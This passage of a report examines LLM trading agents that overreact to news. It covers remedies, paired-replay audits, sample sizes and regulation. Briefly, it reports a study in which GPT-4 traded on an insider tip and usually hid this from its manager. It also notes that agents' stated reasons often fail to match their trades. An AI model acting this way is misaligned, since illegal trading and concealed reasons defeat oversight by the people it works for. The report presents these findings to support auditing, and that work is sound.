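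One sentence about cash cut the share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and it did so in all six pairs. So the model follows a clear instruction about the size of its bets, even though instructions to be rational barely change its beliefs. No rule made it choose better stocks, including the one that required good news before a purchase. That rule's failure fits Wang's earlier result that good headlines had almost no relation to the next week's returns.

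A cash rule limits the damage from overreaction without reducing overreaction. An agent with half its money in cash loses half as much on a misread headline. Wang did not report how these rules affected turnover, so they may not have reduced churn. The rule that applies only in bad markets could increase churn, because a change in the market's label can force the agent to sell a large part of its portfolio and buy it back when the label changes again. The permanent 30% floor avoids those forced trades, and it reduced the largest fall by at least as much.

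### Too slow for a real change

Each of these remedies also weakens the agent's response to news that matters. In Wang's test, the permanent cash floors added 12 and 24 points to returns in the falling market of 2022, but reduced them by 21 and 25 points in 2020, when prices rebounded.

A uniform correction to beliefs has the same drawback. Murphy's power of 0.35 suited search results, most of which were weak and repetitive. If the agent applied it to the buyer's signed statement, which is 81 times as likely if a bid is coming as if not, it would put the probability of a bid at 34% when the correct figure is 90%. Some models may need no damping. The small models Yuan and colleagues tested already appeared to move too little, and a correction designed for an overreacting model would make them worse.

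Partial adjustment gives up more profit when the market reacts to real news faster. Suppose such news will raise a stock by 1%, and an agent that wants a $10,000 position buys a quarter of the remaining amount each morning. The agent earns $72 of the possible $100 if the price rises evenly over ten days, but only $25 if the whole rise comes on the first day.

Training can create the same weakness if the examples are too uniform. Persistence stayed fixed within each of Gao and colleagues' series, so their model never trained on a series whose behavior suddenly changed. A model trained mostly on headlines that turned out not to matter would learn to ignore headlines. A better training set would mix empty, moderate and decisive news so that the model has to learn to tell them apart, much as Gao and colleagues' model had to learn which series were persistent.

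A low churn rate can also be a misleading goal when real changes are rare. Suppose an agent receives 100 alerts a year, of which 95 are worth nothing and five signal a real change worth 500 basis points each. If it trades on all of them at a round-trip cost of 20 basis points, it gains 2,500, pays 2,000 and keeps 500. A more cautious agent that ignores all 95 false alerts but recognizes only one of the five real ones makes 99% fewer trades and keeps 480.

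## How to audit an agent for news-driven churn

To choose a remedy, an agent's owner needs to know whether news makes the agent trade too much, and whether the fault lies in its beliefs or in the rule that turns them into orders. The owner can't determine either from returns alone, but can learn much more by replaying recorded decisions, changing the news in one way at a time, and comparing the agent's beliefs, trades and costs.

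### What to record

For each news item, the program around the agent should store the text, the source, the minute it was published and the minute the agent received it. It should ask the agent for a probability just before and just after the item, then store the order, the stated reason, the price and every cost. Replaying the decision also requires the complete prompt, the settings and the exact model version.

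Most of this is easy to add, since Wang's agents already attach a short reason to every order and a probability would be one more field. But asking for a probability may change what an agent does, so the owner should also run some decisions without asking for one and check whether the orders are similar.

The record should include every trade the agent proposes, even those its limits block or reduce. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) presents a benchmark for portfolio agents that stores both proposed and allowed trades. In one test, Qu and Chen removed most of an agent's information and tools, including its news and memory. This version proposed larger trades than any other, but the limits reduced them, so its portfolio looked normal.

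Failed decisions need a separate label from deliberate decisions to hold, because both leave the portfolio unchanged. In the part of Qu and Chen's four-week live test where the models organized their own work, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its portfolio alone on 9 of 18 days and MiniMax M3 on 8. Gemini had used up its tool calls before submitting a decision, and MiniMax had submitted decisions in an invalid format. After the researchers changed how the program handled such failures, both models traded on each of the six remaining days.

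Finally, nobody should be able to edit the record unnoticed. CLQT gives each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the stored hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole file could still rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so the owner should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

### Six replays

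A replay can cover one decision or a whole period. In a single-decision replay, the agent gets the same prompt as before, including its portfolio, with one change to the news. In a whole-period replay, the first trade that differs from the original run alters the portfolio and therefore every later prompt. A whole-period replay shows the total effect of the changed news on trading and returns, but not which item caused it.

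The owner should first replay some decisions on identical inputs to see how often the agent's orders change anyway. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which leading models repeated their decisions in such replays only 50% to 96% of the time. If one order in five changes when the inputs are identical, clearly more than one in five must change when a headline is altered before the headline counts as a cause.

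| Change | What a sound agent does | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No news | Trades less and earns no more after costs | Trading on news that doesn't pay |
| Swapped news | Earns less than with the right news, or hardly trades on news at all | Buying on a headline's tone |
| Old item sent again | Keeps its belief and its position | Counting one report twice |
| Same-day items in another order | Ends with the same belief | Recency bias, or too much weight on the first item |
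| Report, then its withdrawal | Returns to its belief before the report | Continued belief in a withdrawn report |
| Delayed feed | Holds the same belief about the event but trades less on it | Trading on news the price already reflects |

In the no-news condition, the prompt must state that the news feed is off. Otherwise the agent may reasonably treat the absence of headlines as evidence and lower its estimate, as it should in the takeover example.

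A swapped-news test replaces news about one company with news about another. If the program rewrites the company names to match, as Wang's did, the agent can't notice the swap, and the test measures how strongly headlines affect its trades. If the original names stay in, the agent should ignore the swapped items.

A test of how an agent handles old news items should repeat an earlier story both word for word and reworded, because a simple filter will catch only the exact copy. An agent with no memory can pass only if its prompt includes the earlier story or the agent's current belief.

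To test whether the order of items changes an agent's conclusions, the auditor should shuffle only items whose order carries no information and leave their timestamps unchanged. An agent that gives half weight to its earlier beliefs would fail this test.

An agent may be right to buy on a credible report and sell when the source withdraws it. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's final belief with its belief in a replay where it saw neither the report nor the withdrawal.

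An auditor can delay the agent's news by a day while keeping prices current. If the agent still buys just as much, it isn't accounting for how far the price has moved since the headline. If the delay doesn't reduce the agent's gains after costs, the owner can safely let it read news in daily batches.

### What to measure

Three belief tests described earlier apply directly: excess movement, the martingale slope, and a comparison of the agent's probabilities with how often the events happened. The first two need a correction for noise.

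For trades, the simplest measure is the share of traded value that the agent reverses within five trading days. Some reversals are justified, so the auditor should compare this share with that of the no-news replay.

Turnover per unit of belief change helps show whether churn comes from an agent's beliefs or its trading rule. In the last section's takeover example, the agent with correct beliefs changed them by 30 points in total and traded 3.0% of its portfolio, while the agent that ignored earlier beliefs changed its beliefs by 115 points and traded 11.5%. Both traded 1% per ten points, so they used the same trading rule and only their beliefs differed. If the second agent had changed its beliefs by only 30 points and still traded 11.5%, the excess turnover would have come from its trading rule.

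An audit should compare the agent's gains after costs with the gains from keeping the starting portfolio and from following a simple trading rule. In Wang's benchmark, a rule that bought stocks whose recent average price had risen above their longer-term average earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent. It lost 5.9% in 2022, when some agents did better.

An auditor can also compare each trade with a random one without making more model calls. Wang did this 1,000 times, each time replacing the stock in every order with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, an agent's run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 means no skill. The stocks the agents sold beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500 by 0.32% over the next five days.

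### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A model writes both its order and its reason for the order, and the two can have different causes. In Wang's replays, the agents often named news as their reason, yet they sold stocks with bad headlines about as often when they couldn't see the headlines. An agent can also leave out information it did act on. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid this from its manager.

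Many of the reasons agents give don't fit their trades. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited 13 models trading Chinese shares and found at least one gap, most often in the evidence, at 73% of the 1,070 points where the models traded. In CLQT's year-long test, a separate model rated how well each portfolio followed from the agent's own analysis, and the average was 2.1 out of 5. Part of that mismatch came from software that adjusted the agents' choices afterwards.

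Reading the agent's stated reason can also mislead the reviewer. *ReguSim* (2026) had Claude Fable review 128 orders that broke trading rules. The model wrongly accepted 8 of them when it saw only the order, the account and the rules, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning. When told to check each rule explicitly, it accepted only 2. The effect was unclear for the three other models tested, but it seems wise to judge an order from the records before reading the explanation.

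Factual claims in an agent's explanations are easy to check. Xia and colleagues recommend that each explanation cite the order's number and a saved snapshot of the market, so that an auditor can see, for example, whether trading costs really were high at the time. To check a claim about what caused an order, the auditor has to replay the agent's decision. Suppose the agent cites a headline in explaining 100 orders, and 40 of them disappear when the auditor deletes the headline and reruns the agent. If 25 disappear anyway when the agent is rerun with the original prompt, deleting the headline stopped only 15 more.

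### How many paired runs

Two of Wang's runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points of return apart on average. If returns follow a bell curve, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of

5.2 × √(π ÷ 2) = 6.5 points

A paired run with and without news varies by about this much even if the news has no effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

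pairs = (2.8 × 6.5 ÷ effect)²

The formula gives 14 pairs for an effect of five points, 83 for two points and about 330 for one point. It fits Wang's no-news test well. For 18 pairs, it predicts a 95% interval of three points on either side of the average, and the actual interval ran from −3.4 to +2.7.

Each of Wang's runs contained about 48 decisions, so 83 pairs of runs would take about 8,000 model calls. Adding seeds doesn't test the agent in other kinds of market, so the pairs should also cover several periods.

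Testing beliefs on single decisions is much cheaper. In Murphy's forecasting study, one agent's repeated answers to the same question had a spread of 9.4 points. The difference between two answers then has a spread of 13.3 points, and detecting an average shift of five points takes

(2.8 × 13.3 ÷ 5)² = 56 pairs

or 112 calls. It would take somewhat more if the effect varies from item to item.

### A small audit

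Suppose an agent manages $100,000, decides once a day and pays 10 basis points on everything it trades. The model gives probabilities, and ordinary code sets the positions. The owner replays one year 20 times with news and 20 times without. The variation between seeds matches Wang's, but the other figures are invented.

| Average per run | With news | Without news |
|---|---|---|
| Total belief movement | 30,000 points | 12,000 points |
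| Value traded | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Traded value reversed within five days | 40% | 15% |
| Gain before costs | $9,000 | $8,200 |
| Trading costs | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Gain after costs | $6,000 | $7,000 |

Keeping the starting portfolio would have earned $8,000. Dividing the money equally among the stocks and rebalancing every month would have earned $7,500 after costs.

The agent earned $1,000 (one percentage point) less with news. But with 20 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.8 to +1.8 points, so the owner can't conclude that news reduces returns. The extra trading costs are much more certain. If they fall between $1,500 and $2,100 in every pair, news clearly makes the agent trade more, and the news has to add about $1,800 a year in gains to cover those costs.

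The agent trades $1,000 for every ten points its belief moves, with or without news. The trading rule therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the owner should look at the beliefs. Suppose encouraging news items raise the agent's probability from 20% to 50% on average, but the events happen only 30% of the time. If the starting 20% was accurate, only a third of the movement was justified.

The owner can now correct the beliefs while keeping the trading rule fixed. Cutting the 18,000 points of movement added by news to a third leaves 6,000, so total movement falls from 30,000 points to 18,000. The agent then trades $1.8 million instead of $3.0 million, and its costs fall by $1,200. Overreaction thus accounts for about two thirds of the extra trading. The remaining $600,000 comes from news the agent read correctly, but those trades may still cost more than they earn, and a no-trade band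 might reduce them.

The single-decision replays can suggest a more specific fix. If resending old stories moves the agent's belief by six points on average, while rerunning an identical prompt produces no average change, the agent is counting repeats as new evidence. Merging copies of a story might remove much of the problem without changing the model.

### Keeping hindsight out

The owner should test the agent on each period twice, once with company names hidden and once with real names, and ask the model what it remembers about the stocks. Hiding names is not enough by itself. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes models that worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues.

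Wang checked his replays for look-ahead by randomizing everything after a chosen day. This check can miss a leak if the day is badly chosen. To test it, he planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, including headlines that arrived too early and the next day's returns. His software originally checked days 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period. With those days, it caught every leak in the 2020 and 2022 runs but missed three of the four kinds in all the 2026 runs.

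Those three leaks each reached only one day ahead, and the agents made decisions only every fifth day. None of the days checked in 2026 was a decision day, so there was no prompt for the leaks to change. When Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 clean replays, without any new model calls.

### After a model or prompt changes

An audit applies only to the version tested. Companies that host models sometimes update them without notice, so the owner should replay a fixed set of saved prompts on a schedule, perhaps weekly. The 56 pairs from the earlier calculation would be a reasonable set. The owner should repeat the full audit for any planned change to the model, prompt, memory or news source, since even a small repair can change how often an agent trades, as it did in Qu and Chen's live test.

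The new version should also be tested on some prompts that nobody used while developing it. Otherwise a developer might keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes these particular tests.

### What CLQT measures

CLQT covers much of this audit. It records the news shown, the analysis, the proposed and final trades, and the costs, and it compares each agent with eight passive or simple strategies. But its records have no field for the agent's estimate of an event's probability before and after each news item, so an auditor can't run the belief tests from them.

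Its measure closest to churn is called Composure. Half of the score depends on whether turnover rises when stock prices become more volatile, and the other half on how consistently the agent follows its strategy. Of the ten combinations of model and setup in the year-long test, only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite working alone traded noticeably more in volatile periods. An agent could score well on Composure and still trade on every headline in a calm market.

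Qu and Chen also ran a no-news test with the same Gemini model under a fixed procedure. Removing the news halved the length of the model's written analysis but left its turnover at 15% per decision. Its Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) rose by 0.12 on average, well within the typical variation of 0.42 between repeated runs. So news changed what this agent wrote much more than how much it traded. The test covered one small model in one rising market. Because the agent made decisions every two weeks, the test would have missed any churn between decisions.

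### What regulators require

Regulators require firms to test and monitor automated trading, but none of the rules summarized in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* requires a test for overreaction. In the European Union, investment firms must test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time, keep records and be able to shut them off. In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator added that firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they get from others, and that its expectations on governance and explainability also apply to AI.

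US brokers must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail that can recreate the originals. It is unsettled whether this covers an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but doesn't list algorithmic trading among them. In April 2026, US bank regulators updated their guidance on checking financial models, but the guidance doesn't cover agents.

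FINRA, which oversees US brokers, is more specific about agents. In its report for 2026, it warned of agents acting beyond what a user authorized or intended, and called for testing, monitoring and human oversight. In its report for 2027, it again asks firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for its position on agents at retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

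A firm could use paired replays to meet a general duty to test, but no rule in the survey sets a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should check the agent's account of a decision. A firm could therefore keep every required record of its orders and still be unable to show whether news caused those orders.

### Agents outside finance

Most of the replays work for any agent that revises a plan. For example, an agent that routes delivery trucks using weather reports should keep its routes when the same storm warning arrives twice, choose the same routes whichever of two reports it reads first, and drop a detour when the forecaster withdraws the warning, if the trucks haven't left. Churn here is the cost of detours that the agent soon cancels, and the baseline is keeping the original routes.

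The delay test needs a different standard for trucking than for trading. A trader gains little from news that others have already acted on, but a storm warning stays useful until the trucks leave. A sound agent should therefore respond to a late warning if it can still avoid the storm.

Akke and colleagues showed that belief tests work outside finance by testing agents that choose chemistry experiments. They also inferred the agents' beliefs from their choice of experiments, which could help when an agent gives no probabilities. But an auditor has to decide what counts as old news in each field. A second copy of a laboratory report adds no evidence, while a sound agent should respond to a second measurement of the same reaction, even if the number is identical.
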